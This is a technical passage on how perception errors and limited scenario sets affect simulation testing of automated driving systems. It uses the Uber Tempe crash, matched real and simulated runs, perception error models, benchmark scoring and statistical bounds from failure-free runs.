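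The remaining errors concern an object's class and its track, the record linking detections of the same object over time. Forecasting software uses the class to judge how the object is likely to behave and the track to see where it has been heading. On one of Uber's test cars, errors in an object's class erased its track.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed how the system classified her and where it predicted she would go.

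| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
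| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors first detected her when the car was about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash. But whenever it changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions in predicting her path. Without them it had no evidence that she was moving, so it usually predicted she would stay where she was. When her classification stayed the same long enough for a new track to form, the system assumed that, as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, she would travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

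A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact could still have prevented the crash. At that point, when the system first classified the woman as a bicycle, the car was just under 50 metres away from her. It was travelling at 20 m/s and needed about 42 metres to stop, because Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s³. By the time the system recognised the emergency, the car was little more than 20 metres away.

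The system then delayed braking for one second, during which the car travelled almost 19 metres. Uber had built in this pause because it worried that false alarms would trigger needless extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, had been looking down until about a second before the crash. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

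If engineers had tested the same planning software in this situation with a ground-truth object list, the list would have contained one pedestrian with an unbroken track across the road. According to the NTSB, the system could predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The simulated car would therefore probably have braked in time, giving the engineers false confidence in the software. The one-second pause would also have seemed pointless, because a ground-truth list contains no false detections to guard against.

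Two companies simulated the crash afterwards, with very different assumptions about perception. Volvo tested whether the XC90's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, would have helped. Its simulation assumed ideal sensors and varied the woman's speed and angle of crossing. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

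In Volvo's simulation, the car detected the pedestrian from 50 metres away and warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. In the recording from Uber's forward camera, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Volvo's camera may have performed better in the dark, but a simulation with ideal sensors cannot show whether it did. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, gives the simulation result some support. Thatcham sent a motorised dummy with a bicycle across a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided it or slowed considerably before hitting it.

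Uber's simulation used its own driving software from September 2018, which no longer discarded an object's track when its classification changed. This software classified the woman correctly from about 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes this as a simulation of the sensor data from the crash, so the perception software had to work with what the sensors had recorded. This made it a more demanding test than Volvo's, but it was one case, and Uber's engineers had had six months to study it.

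### Matched runs of a model car

Researchers need to run the same drive in simulation and in reality to learn how often simplified perception misleads a test, because a single crash can't show this. Lambertenghi and colleagues did so with their model car. Their easier scenario has two obstacles on straights, and the harder one has obstacles at a bend. They also ran part of the experiment in a second room with a different track. The table gives the number of failed runs out of the total, where a failure means hitting an obstacle or leaving the road.

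| Scenario and driving system | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easier, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Harder, modular with true obstacle positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | – | – |
| Harder, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
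| Second room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |
| Second room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

In the ordinary simulated runs, the modular system had to detect obstacles itself instead of receiving a list of objects. The simulator rendered depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance. The perception software converted the pixels into 3D points and grouped neighbouring points into obstacles, exactly as it did on the real track, but the simulated images lacked the flaws of the real sensor's images. A test that includes the perception software can therefore still hide perception errors if the sensor data is too clean.

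Lambertenghi and colleagues call these depth images "single-channel" because each pixel has one value. The term is unrelated to single-channel lidar. A 256 by 192 pixel image contains 49,152 distances spread over both height and width.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the team bypassed its perception software and gave the planner the true obstacle positions. The car then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The simulated path also moved much closer to the real one. The Fréchet distance between them, roughly the widest gap between two paths followed from start to finish, fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

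The simulator modelled the car itself rather badly. For the same steering commands, the simulated car's left turns had a radius 45% smaller than the real car's. But when the planner had the right obstacle positions, the simulated and real runs had the same outcomes, probably because the controller kept correcting the car's path. This strengthens the case that perception caused the failures, which the researchers attribute to obstacles that appeared late to the perception software.

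These runs also directly test how well a simulation that uses a ground-truth object list predicts failures on the track. A researcher running such a simulation would have forecast none. The forecast was correct when the car received obstacle positions from motion-capture cameras around the track, but wrong when the same car relied on its own depth sensor.

The mixed-reality runs reproduced the real failures best, with the same mix of collisions and departures from the road, and the collisions happened at the same place. The obstacles were clean renderings, so flaws in the rest of the depth image, combined with the real car's movement, were apparently enough to cause failures.

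The two vehicle-in-the-loop failures are harder to interpret. Flaws in the real depth sensor can't explain them, because these runs used a real car but rendered depth images. The two failures also happened in different places from the real failures. The car's movement may have contributed to them, or they may be due to chance. By a Fisher exact test, a difference at least as large as two failures against none would occur 47% of the time if the true failure rates were equal.

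The end-to-end system has no object list that researchers could replace with the true one. Its training images came from 50 laps of real driving in the first room. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, the simulator's images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, while the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. This fits the system's results in the harder scenario, where it failed only with fully rendered images.

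Simulation underestimated the end-to-end system's performance in the first room but overestimated it in the second. There, the system passed all three simulated runs but left the road in all three real ones, where the camera images contained an unfamiliar background and floor colour. Knowing the simulator's error in the first room would not have helped predict its error in the second.

The evidence is thin. In the comparison that isolates perception, the system failed in four of eight real runs, but in none of eight with true obstacle positions. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08 for this difference, the same as for the original comparison between simulation and reality. A system that failed 30% of the time would still get through eight runs in a row about 6% of the time.

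The number of runs also depended on the results, because the team repeated each real test at least five times and continued until it had at least four successes. The Fisher test assumes that the number was fixed in advance, so the 8% is only approximate. Under this rule, a series that goes beyond five runs always ends with a success, which makes the raw failure rate slightly too low. Leaving out the final run corrects for this and gives four failures in seven (57%) instead of four in eight (50%).

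The real runs were also idealised, because the modular system took the car's position from the motion-capture cameras, which had a mean error of 0.40 millimetres in a calibration test. No road car has anything comparable, so the experiment does not test the effect of positioning errors. The track measured four metres by four, and the depth sensor had a range of five metres. The experiment shows that clean sensor data can hide failures, but estimating how often this happens on roads would require comparisons with full-size vehicles.

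### Planners with real detector output

Zhu and colleagues measured how much perception errors affect a planner, using a 51-minute recording of a full-size car driving through a city centre. Each planner drove in closed-loop simulation for 16 seconds at a time and replanned every half second, while the other road users moved as they had in the recording. A drive succeeded if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, obeyed the traffic rules and did not stall.

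The team tested two planners. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that tries several paths in a short internal simulation and picks the one with the best score. Diffusion Planner is a neural network trained on human driving. Each planner received either the true objects within the cameras' view or the output of a camera-based detector. The detectors were StreamPETR, Sparse4D and Autoware's version of StreamPETR. The team tested each detector as released and again after adapting it to the cameras on its car.

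| Source of the object list | Average precision for vehicles | PDM-Closed: success | PDM-Closed: collisions | Diffusion Planner: success | Diffusion Planner: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 89.7% | 6.9% | 56.8% | 29.5% |
| StreamPETR, as released | 0.029 | 71.4% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 38.3% |
| StreamPETR, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 15.2% | 60.7% | 25.8% |
| Sparse4D, as released | 0.346 | 79.9% | 17.0% | 56.1% | 31.0% |
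| Sparse4D, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 15.2% | 58.0% | 27.3% |
| Autoware's version, as released | 0.204 | 76.3% | 19.9% | 59.4% | 26.9% |
| Autoware's version, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 12.7% | 58.9% | 27.2% |

Testing PDM-Closed with the true objects hid a large share of its failures. The planner failed in 10.3% of drives when given the true objects and in 17.6% to 28.6% when it relied on a detector, or 1.7 to 2.8 times as often. Most of the extra failures were collisions.

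Diffusion Planner, by contrast, succeeded more often with four of the six detector outputs than with the true objects. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the planner's own weaknesses limit its success, which is plausible, since it failed in 43% of drives even with the true objects. Still, the result means that a score with true objects is not always an upper limit on what a planner can achieve with real perception, because a neural network can react badly to a correctly reported vehicle and do better when the detector misses it.

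PDM-Closed beat the other planner with every object list, by 33 percentage points with true objects and by 17 to 24 with detectors. Perfect perception therefore gave the right ranking in this experiment but exaggerated the margin. The ranking of two planners only a few points apart could easily have reversed.

Average precision predicted the driving results poorly. PDM-Closed did best with a detector that scored 0.405 and worse with two that scored about 0.45. It also succeeded in 71.4% of drives with a detector whose average precision was close to zero. This may be partly because a vehicle counts as found only if its reported position is close enough to the true one. A car reported five metres too near counts as both a missed vehicle and a false detection, but the planner still brakes for it. Many of the drives may also have required no reaction to other vehicles. Running the planner with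 an empty object list would show how many.

The small differences in the table deserve little weight. The 16-second drives started one second apart, so neighbouring drives shared most of their traffic. A 51-minute recording contains only about 190 non-overlapping 16-second stretches. The detections also appear to come from the recorded camera images, which could not change when the planner's car left the recorded path. If the car had moved half a lane to the left to look past a lorry, it would not have gained a better view.

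*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) suggests that detector quality matters only at a few moments. The study used 1,440 recorded traffic situations from nuPlan and gave planners the objects that a camera detector would report at a lower and a higher image resolution. Resolution affected PDM-Closed's collision score in only 24 situations, or fewer than 2%. A simple IDM planner reacted in too few situations to compare the two planners' responses. However, these were open-loop tests of single moments, so they leave out errors that build up over several seconds.

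In Tempe, the harm came from such a build-up. The system repeatedly changed the woman's class over more than four seconds, and these changes kept erasing the evidence that she was walking across the road. One wrong class on an otherwise steady track might have delayed the system by a few tenths of a second. Average precision does not capture such a sequence of errors. A statistical error model, like the kind *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses to study vehicle control, captures it only if the model also represents how one error follows another.

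## Adding realistic perception errors to a simulator

A *perception error model* is a statistical model that turns the ground-truth object list into the flawed list a real perception system would report. It sits between the simulator and the planner and stands in for both the sensors and the perception software, so the simulator doesn't have to render images or lidar points. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write it as

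$$\tilde W = W + E,\qquad R = DP(\tilde W)$$

Here $W$ is the true list of surrounding objects, $E$ the error, $\tilde W$ the list the planner receives, $DP$ the planner and $R$ its response. The plus sign is shorthand, because an error can also remove an object, add one or change its class.

### Why the timing of misses matters

The simplest error model drops objects from the list at random, with the same chance in every frame. Suppose the perception software delivers ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a whole second is $0.1^{10}=10^{-10}$.

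Real misses tend to come in runs. According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. A dark coat is still dark a tenth of a second later. A two-state Markov chain can represent this, because it makes the chance of a detection depend on whether the software detected the object in the previous frame. If $\pi$ is the overall share of missed frames and $q$ the chance that a missed object stays missed, then

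$$P(n\text{ misses in a row})=\pi q^{\,n-1},\qquad P(\text{detected}\to\text{missed})=\frac{\pi(1-q)}{1-\pi}$$

The second formula keeps the overall miss rate at $\pi$. With $\pi=0.1$ and $q=0.9$, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a whole second is $0.1\times0.9^9\approx0.039$, nearly 400 million times the chance if misses were independent.

| | Independent misses | Misses that persist ($q=0.9$) |
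|---|---|---|
| Share of frames missed | 10% | 10% |
| Average length of a gap | 1.1 frames | 10 frames |
| Chance of missing a given second entirely | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.039 |
| A gap of a second or more begins | once in 35 years | once in 26 seconds |

A test that scores each image separately would give both detectors the same miss rate, but they would behave very differently on the road, partly because tracking software fills in short gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. With the numbers above, the probability of 14 misses in a row is $10^{-14}$ if misses are independent and 0.025 if they tend to persist from one image to the next.

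Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) set the chain's numbers by hand in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. They varied the share of missed frames from none to all, and the average time in a state up to ten seconds. A research group without recorded sensor data can do the same to find out how long a gap a planner can tolerate, but not how often such gaps occur.

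### Fitting the model to recorded drives

Piazzoni and colleagues estimated the parameters of the 2023 model from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded 20-second drives with objects labelled twice a second. They replayed the raw sensor data through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and matched each object it reported to a labelled object within 10 metres. They counted any labelled object without a match as a miss.

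Next they divided the area around the car into cells 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and split each cell into four levels of object visibility. Each combination of cell and visibility level has its own Markov chain, defined by two probabilities, and its own Gaussian distribution of position errors, defined by five numbers: a mean and a spread for distance, the same for angle, and the correlation between the two. The distance error is the ratio of perceived to true distance, so if its mean in some cell were 0.92, a car 50 metres away would on average appear at 46 metres.

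A grid reaching 100 metres would have 480 such combinations, some of which rarely contain objects, and 3,360 numbers to estimate. The team therefore smoothed the estimates by pulling each one towards the average of the neighbouring cells at the same visibility level, more strongly where there were fewer observations.

During a simulation, the model looks up the combination for each object, randomly determines whether the planner receives the object, and then draws its reported position. The errors depend on where the object is relative to the car, so unlike detections taken from a recording, they change if the car takes a different path.

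In the chain, the chance of a miss depends on whether the detector missed the object at the previous step, but the model draws position errors independently at every step. Real position errors also persist, so a simulated pedestrian can jump around more than it would in a real detector's output. Because the labels are half a second apart, the chain can't represent shorter gaps in detection, and running it at ten steps a second without converting the probabilities makes the gaps five times too short.

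### Camera and lidar in 4,500 simulated runs

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted the model three times, with Apollo using only the front camera, only lidar, or camera, lidar and radar together. They then ran Apollo's planner in three scenarios. In one, a pedestrian steps into the road after 400 metres. In another, the car catches up with a vehicle driving at 7 m/s and may overtake it. The last combines the two. They ran each of the nine combinations of sensors and scenario 500 times and added 250 error-free runs per scenario as a baseline. They counted coming within a metre of the obstacle as a collision.

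| Runs that came within 1 m of the obstacle | Front camera | Lidar | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model did, so missed detections don't explain the camera's result. The team attributes the failures to large position errors, which hid the coming collision from the planner. The 99.2% failure rate therefore depends on how the model draws those errors. The pedestrian's path across the road is still recognisable when the reported position is steadily three metres off, but not when it jumps by three metres at every step. A rerun with persistent position errors would show how much of the failure rate comes from the camera and how much from the error model.

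The car drove more slowly and had fewer near-collisions when there was a vehicle ahead as well as the pedestrian. The difference between 61.6% and 59.0% is small enough to be due to chance.

Zero failures in 500 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%. The comparison is also weak evidence about cameras in general, because it concerns a hypothetical car with nuScenes sensors and Apollo's software. Zhu and colleagues found that camera detectors can improve greatly once engineers adapt them to the car's own cameras.

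### Whether the images need to look real

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, argue that "photorealism may be unnecessary" as long as the simulated perception is accurate in the same situations as the real one. The reasoning is easiest to follow if we split the probability of a whole drive into its steps. With $s_t$ for the true state at step $t$, $z_t$ for the object list and $a_t$ for the car's action,

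$$P(\text{drive})=\prod_t P(z_t\mid s_{1:t},z_{1:t-1})\;P(a_t\mid z_{1:t})\;P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Only the first factor involves sensors and perception. If the error model reproduces it accurately, and the traffic and vehicle models are also accurate, simulated crashes are as frequent as real ones, even with crude graphics. The argument is sound, but accurately reproducing the first factor is hard. It includes the earlier object lists $z_{1:t-1}$, so the error model has to match the timing of errors as well as their average size. The argument also doesn't apply to an end-to-end network, which has no object list.

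Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) at Five AI, a British self-driving company, tested the idea in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*. They ran a lidar detector on simulated data in CARLA and trained a small neural network to predict the detector's misses and position errors from properties such as an object's position, speed and occlusion. In one test, the car follows a vehicle that suddenly changes lanes and reveals a parked car.

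| Source of the object list | Hardest braking, as a share of the maximum | Average distance from the car's position in the detector run |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar detector | 100% | – |
| Trained error model | 100% | 0.4 m |
| Simpler model of misses, exact positions | 52% | 1.6 m |
| Random position and speed errors, no misses | 38% | 4.9 m |
| Ground truth | 9% | 4.9 m |

Adding random noise to a perfect object list is the easiest way to make it look realistic, but here it brought the car's path no closer to the one it took with the real detector. The paths differed mainly because the real detector found the parked car late.

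On CARLA's much longer leaderboard routes, which used a different detector, the car hit other vehicles 60 times with the detector, 63 times with the error model and 23 times with ground truth. The median time between collisions was 41 seconds with the detector, 63 with the error model and 471 with ground truth. The error model therefore somewhat overestimated this time, but was far closer to the detector than ground truth was. In the parked-car test, the error model also cut the computing time per frame by a factor of about 20.

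This error model had no memory of earlier frames, which seems to contradict the timing example. It probably did not need that memory because occlusion was one of its inputs. A car hidden behind a lorry is usually still hidden a tenth of a second later, so the model keeps missing it without a Markov chain. Modelling persistent misses from causes that are not inputs, such as dark paint, would still require one.

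### Phantom objects

Both models process the true objects one by one, so neither can produce an object that isn't there. In the CARLA test, the car completed an average of 82% of its route with the real detector and 94% with the error model. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the difference to false detections, because the real detector sometimes mistook street furniture for an obstacle, which disrupted the planner.

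*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) presents a later model that includes phantoms. The model is a neural network that receives all the true objects and the map, plus 128 spare slots for objects that don't exist. Random numbers vary its output, so the same scene can produce many lists of detected objects. Because the network processes the whole scene together, it can imitate duplicate detections of one car, or an error that affects a whole row of parked cars.

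The team trained versions of the network to imitate three camera detectors, including DETR3D. Removing the spare slots increased the difference in precision between DETR3D and its imitation by a third. A simple learned planner produced plans with collisions in 3.40% of scenes when given DETR3D's real output and 3.56% when given the imitation's.

Hanselmann and colleagues then searched for random numbers that would make the planner crash, keeping each within three standard deviations of its mean. For the detector BEVFormer, this raised the collision rate from 3.36% to 6.20%. The harmful errors were generally no larger than the detector's ordinary ones, so a planner that handles typical errors can still fail when errors of that size combine badly. These were open-loop tests of three-second plans, and a car that replans several times a second might recover from some of these errors.

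EMPERROR generates each object list separately, so it doesn't represent how long an error lasts. The model from Piazzoni and colleagues includes persistent misses but, unlike EMPERROR, no phantoms. A realistic test needs phantoms that persist for realistic lengths of time, because one that lasts for a single frame may have no effect, while one that lasts for a second can cause an emergency stop.

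Some later work inserts chosen errors instead of imitating a particular detector. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) first filters the ground-truth list to remove objects the car could not have seen, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, and then inserts faults between perception and motion control. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reduces perception errors to random jumps, measurement noise and a bounded bias, which are simple enough to use in a mathematical analysis of a car's controller.

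### Rare errors

Innes and Ramamoorthy simulated a car following 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h when the leading car braked sharply. They fitted their error model to a camera detector's results on 37,498 labelled obstacles. The following car never crashed in 10,000 ordinary runs.

To estimate the crash probability anyway, they used importance sampling. The simulator draws misses from a distribution $q$ that makes them more common at dangerous moments, and then corrects for this by weighting each crash by how likely its errors were under the original model $p$:

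$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{crash}_i]\prod_t\frac{p(z_{i,t})}{q(z_{i,t})}$$

If the original model misses the leading car 1% of the time and the simulator misses it 50% of the time, each simulated miss multiplies the weight by 0.02. With this method, 52 of 100 runs ended in a crash, and the estimated crash probability was $5\times10^{-15}$. Ordinary simulation would need about 200 trillion runs to produce one crash.

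That number depends on the accuracy of the error model. The method multiplies the probabilities frame by frame, which treats misses as independent given the current situation. For a 99% accurate detector processing 20 images a second, Innes and Ramamoorthy put the chance of a one-second miss at $10^{-40}$. If a missed object instead stays missed in the next frame with probability 0.9, the chance is $0.01\times0.9^{19}$, or about 1 in 740. The independence assumption therefore matters far more than the efficiency of the sampling. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out phantom detections, weather and time of day, and that they assume its probabilities are accurate.

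Importance sampling can't produce a kind of error that was absent from the data. The nuScenes drives total about five and a half hours, so an error that occurs once in 100 hours of driving has only about a 5% chance of appearing in them.

### One model, one car

An error model describes the errors of one set of sensors with one version of the perception software, in the places and weather of the recordings. If engineers move a camera or retrain the detector, they have to fit the model again.

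Adding realistic perception errors to a simulator also can't establish which errors are dangerous, because that depends on the planner. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) replaced the planner in UniAD, a neural driving system with separate perception and planning stages, and kept its perception network unchanged. In closed-loop simulation, UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. The best of sixteen rule-based planners completed the route in 31 of them. Look concludes that UniAD's planner caused these 31 crashes. However, the planners drove differently, so the perception network received different camera images, which may have been easier in some of those 31 runs.

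Piazzoni and colleagues regard an error model as valid only if the car behaves the same with the model as with its real perception system. Sadeghi and colleagues could check this because they simulated the sensors too. A proper check of a model fitted to real recordings requires physical tests. Comparing the simulated errors with the recorded ones is easier, but it doesn't establish that the car would react to both in the same way.

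### How often an error changes the decision

Most perception errors have little effect on driving. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rates a phantom object by how much speed the car would lose in reacting to it, and a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid it. On two public datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. The paper recommends the ratings for finding errors worth a closer look, not as a replacement for closed-loop tests.

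*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (September 2026) also compared two image resolutions for a braking rule and a learned planner on nuScenes. The table shows how often changing the resolution changed the score of the resulting decision.

| Driving software and score | Situations in which the score changed | Share of these made worse by the higher resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Braking rule, nuScenes | 273 of 3,376 (8%) | 40% |
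| PDM-Closed, nuPlan, safety | 45 of 1,440 (3%) | 44% |
| IDM, nuPlan, safety | 5 of 1,440 (0.3%) | 40% |
| Learned planner, nuScenes, distance from the human path | 1,612 of 2,655 (61%) | 49% |

The safety score covers insufficient clearance as well as collisions. The learned planner's high figure has a lot to do with how the study scored it, because any shift in the planned path changes its distance from the human's path. The braking rule has only three commands, and most differences between two object lists do not change the command.

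Better detection often made the decision worse. In one image, the software detected a bus at the higher resolution that it had missed at the lower one. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software misjudged its position and placed it inside, which triggered hard braking. An error model that lowers the miss rate but leaves the position errors unchanged could reproduce this effect.

The study compared two imperfect versions of a detector with each other. If both missed the same black car, the decision stayed the same and the situation counted as unaffected. The result therefore doesn't show that perception errors matter in only a few percent of situations.

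The main results also come from single moments in open loop, where a late reaction can't put the car in a worse position for the next decision. The study continued some of the nuPlan situations for eight seconds in closed loop, but with replayed perception. In the 70 cases where the safety score changed, the single-moment result predicted the direction of the change 57% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 73%), which may be no better than chance.

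## What a small set of scenarios can show

Even with realistic perception errors, a simulator tests a car only in the scenarios researchers give it, and these are often few. The meaning of a pass depends first on how researchers define a scenario, which can be anything from a one-sentence description to a complete list of numerical values.

### From a sentence to numbers

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, define three levels of detail. A *functional scenario* describes a situation in words. A *logical scenario* turns the words into parameters and gives each parameter a range. A *concrete scenario* fixes one value for every parameter, and only a concrete scenario can run as a test. *SceML* (2021) illustrates the levels with a bicycle crossing in front of a turning car. A pedestrian crossing works in the same way,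 here with invented ranges:

| Level | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian walks into the car's lane from behind a parked van |
| Logical | Car speed 30–50 km/h; walking speed 0.8–2.0 m/s; distance to the car when the pedestrian enters the lane 10–40 m; lane width 2.75–3.5 m |
| Concrete | 40 km/h; 1.4 m/s; 18 m; 3.0 m |

Ten values for each of the four parameters give 10,000 concrete scenarios, whose outcomes can differ. Suppose the car reacts after half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². From 40 km/h it stops in 14.4 metres, so it passes the concrete scenario in the table. From 50 km/h it needs 20.7 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. If a paper reports only that its planner "handles a pedestrian crossing", readers can't tell which of these two scenarios was tested. Engineers have systematic ways of choosing values, such as testing the ends of each range,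 but Menzel and colleagues point out that the approach they discuss has no method for deciding how much coverage is enough.

A logical scenario can also include a probability distribution for each parameter. In *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Shenoy, Kim and colleagues write such scenarios as short programs. In one, a badly parked car pulls out in front of the tested car, and the program picks the parking angle at random, between 10 and 20 degrees to either side. Without distributions, researchers can count the failures in their test, but they can't use that count to work out a failure rate outside it.

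The term "concrete scenario" is ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix a list of attributes from those that fix whole trajectories. Log replay fixes the trajectories of the other road users. When other road users react to the planner, two planners that start with the same attribute values can face different traffic a few seconds later.

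### Benchmarks in use

The standard benchmarks contain many scenarios but a modest number of scenario types. Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, has 44 types with five routes each (*Expand-and-Prune*, 2026). The routes are about 150 metres long, and they cover 12 towns and 23 weather conditions, according to *BLUE* (2026). Longest6 v2, also in CARLA, has longer routes but only seven scenario types (*CLEAR*, 2026). NAVSIM scores a planner's path over four seconds, starting from recorded camera images.

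| Benchmark | Test set | Best score | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 | Routes of 7 to 10 km, 39 scenario types | 6.9 (June 2024) | – |
| CARLA Town13 validation | 20 routes of 12.4 km on average, 38 types, 1 town | 4.0 | 58.5 (rules, true state) |
| Longest6 v2 | 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, 7 types, 6 towns | 62 | 73 (rules, true state) |
| Bench2Drive | 220 routes of 150 m, 44 types, 12 towns | 95.2 | 97.0 (rules, true state) |
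| nuPlan | Val14: 1,118 recorded scenarios, 4 cities | 93.6 | – |
| NAVSIM v1 | "navtest" recordings | 95.3 | 94.8 (human) |
| NAVSIM v2 | "navhard" recordings, plus synthetic views | 57.1 | 51.3 (planner, true state) |

The first score comes from CARLA's announcement *LLM4AD and Tuebingen AI announced as winners of the CARLA CVPR Challenge* (2024). Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues set the other three CARLA records in the table with a neural network called TransFuser v6, as reported in *LEAD* (2025). The nuPlan and NAVSIM scores come from *DriveZero* (2026), a report by the carmaker Xiaomi. The nuPlan score is an average over Val14 and two other test sets.

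All the scores run up to 100, but they measure different things. In CARLA, the main measure is the driving score:

$$DS=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}RC_i\prod_j p_{ij}$$

$RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and every infraction multiplies it by a penalty $p_{ij}$, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hits one pedestrian and then completes the route scores 50. A score of 95.2 can therefore sound better than it is. TransFuser v6 completed only 86.8% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, so on about one route in eight it either committed an infraction or didn't finish.

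On long routes, the same formula rewarded stopping early. A car that hits ten vehicles over a full route scores $100\times0.6^{10}=0.6$ points, but if it stops after a fifth of the route, with two collisions, it scores $20\times0.6^2=7.2$. The CARLA team found that participants had discovered this strategy, and in March 2025 it introduced Leaderboard 2.1, whose penalties no longer multiply. The team advises against comparing scores from the two versions.

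Route length alone explains much of the spread in the table. A car with an independent 86.8% chance of passing each scenario would get through the roughly 100 scenarios of a Town13 route without an infraction less than once in a million attempts. Length can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues list HiP-AD, a camera-based network, slightly ahead of SimLingo on Bench2Drive, at 86.8 to 85.1. On the longer routes of Longest6 v2, HiP-AD scored 7 and SimLingo 22.

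A benchmark can also miss an improvement. The Xiaomi team trained a version of its planner among vehicles controlled by copies of the planner, to make the traffic more natural, and uses this version for real-world deployment. The gain on nuPlan was small, which the team attributes to the IDM vehicles in nuPlan's tests.

### What a series of passes proves

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

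$$p_{95}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n$$

For 500 failure-free runs, such as those of Apollo's planner with simulated lidar errors, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. But this bound holds only for the distribution the runs came from. Those runs differed mainly in their random perception errors, so 500 passes with a walking pedestrian are little evidence that the planner can handle one who starts to run, and no evidence that it can handle a roundabout.

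To draw conclusions about untested situations, we have to count scenario types instead of runs. Suppose the system fails a fraction $f$ of all scenario types. If researchers draw three types at random and the system passes all three, the same formula with $n=3$ gives an upper bound on $f$ of 63%. Repeating each type 500 times gives 1,500 runs, but using $n=1{,}500$ would wrongly lower the bound to 0.2%, because the sample still contains only three types. The repetitions only strengthen the evidence that the system passes those three.

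| Failure-free result | What the bound applies to | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 500 runs of one scenario | Failure rate in that scenario | 0.6% |
| 5 random routes of one type | Failure rate in that type | 45% |
| 3 random types, however often repeated | Share of all types that the system fails | 63% |
| 44 random types | Share of all types that the system fails | 6.6% |
| 299 random types | Share of all types that the system fails | 1% |

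The 63% doesn't measure how often a system would crash on the road, because it might encounter the scenario types it fails once every few years or on every trip.

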